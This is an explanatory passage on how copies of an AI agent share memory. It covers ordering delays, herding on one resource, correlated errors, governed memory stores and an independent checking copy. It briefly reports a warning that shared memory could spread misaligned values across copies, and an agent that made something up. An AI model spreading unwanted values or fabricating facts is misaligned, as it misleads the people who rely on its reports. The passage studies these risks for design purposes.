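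Timing was again a problem in the meals and trips. Nearly every request reached the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases was it in that agent's context when it ordered. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without it. A shared memory can keep copies together only if they read it before they act.

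### When agreement does harm

Copies that read the same evidence may all make the same choice when the department needs them to choose differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to pick one of two resources. A could serve six agents and B could serve two. The agents didn't know these capacities and couldn't see one another's choices, but they shared a record of one recent success at A. When all nine chose A, six jobs finished and B went unused. If each agent had chosen A with probability 0.81, an average of 7.29 jobs would have finished.

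The agents had identical prompts, so no agent was instructed to go elsewhere. *Adaptive Load Balancing*, a 1995 study of much simpler learning programs, found the same effect. Programs that shared their data all chose whichever resource was least busy and overloaded it. In a purchasing department, a hundred copies might all read that Harlow has spare stock and order it on the same morning.

Sharing also makes the copies' errors more alike, so they cancel less when the company combines several answers. Suppose four copies estimate a fair price, each with a typical error of 10 euros. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for the error of their average, which comes to about 5 euros if the errors are independent, 7.9 if their correlation is 0.5, and 10 if all four rely on the same wrong note.

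Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) warns that a shared memory could also spread an unwanted value from one copy to many, though it calls this risk speculative.

### Choosing what to share

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a trade-off in how much memory agents share. Agents that share too little repeat one another's mistakes, while agents that share too much become alike and make the same mistakes together. In their system, agents keep memories private by default, and a person decides which ones enter the common store. Before this review began, one memory file had acquired three plausible but false entries. An agent also made something up after the review began, and the operator turned the incident into a new rule. These observations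 come from one system, with no comparison group. Human review is also slow, and it passes on the reviewer's biases to every agent.

Consolidating each user's memories before pooling them may also help. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents performed better with this step, even though the shared store was smaller. The researchers rebuilt the private memories for each run, so differences between those memories could explain part of the gain.

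The best arrangement depends on which failure would cost the company most:

| Main risk | Suitable arrangement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeat known mistakes or give out conflicting facts | One common store with a log of changes | A false entry reaches everyone |
| One copy develops its own priorities or aims | Read-only rules and few private notes | Every copy follows a bad rule |
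| Copies have different jobs | Common facts plus private notes | Private habits grow apart |
| All copies make the same error | Private stores, compared before each merge | Copies differ between merges |

A purchasing department could use different arrangements for different kinds of memory. Prices and delivery dates belong in a common store because anyone can check them. The manager decides how much to pay for faster delivery, so that belongs in a read-only store. Judgements such as "Harlow is reliable" could stay private to each copy until the weekly merge. If 5 copies have recorded that judgement and 20 others that deal with Harlow have recorded the opposite, someone can look into the disagreement before the merge. Rolling back the store later would remove a bad judgement but not the orders that copies had placed because of it.

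The company should also keep at least one copy outside the shared memory to check the others' work. That copy would need the invoices and delivery records for each order, but not the conclusions the other copies drew from them.
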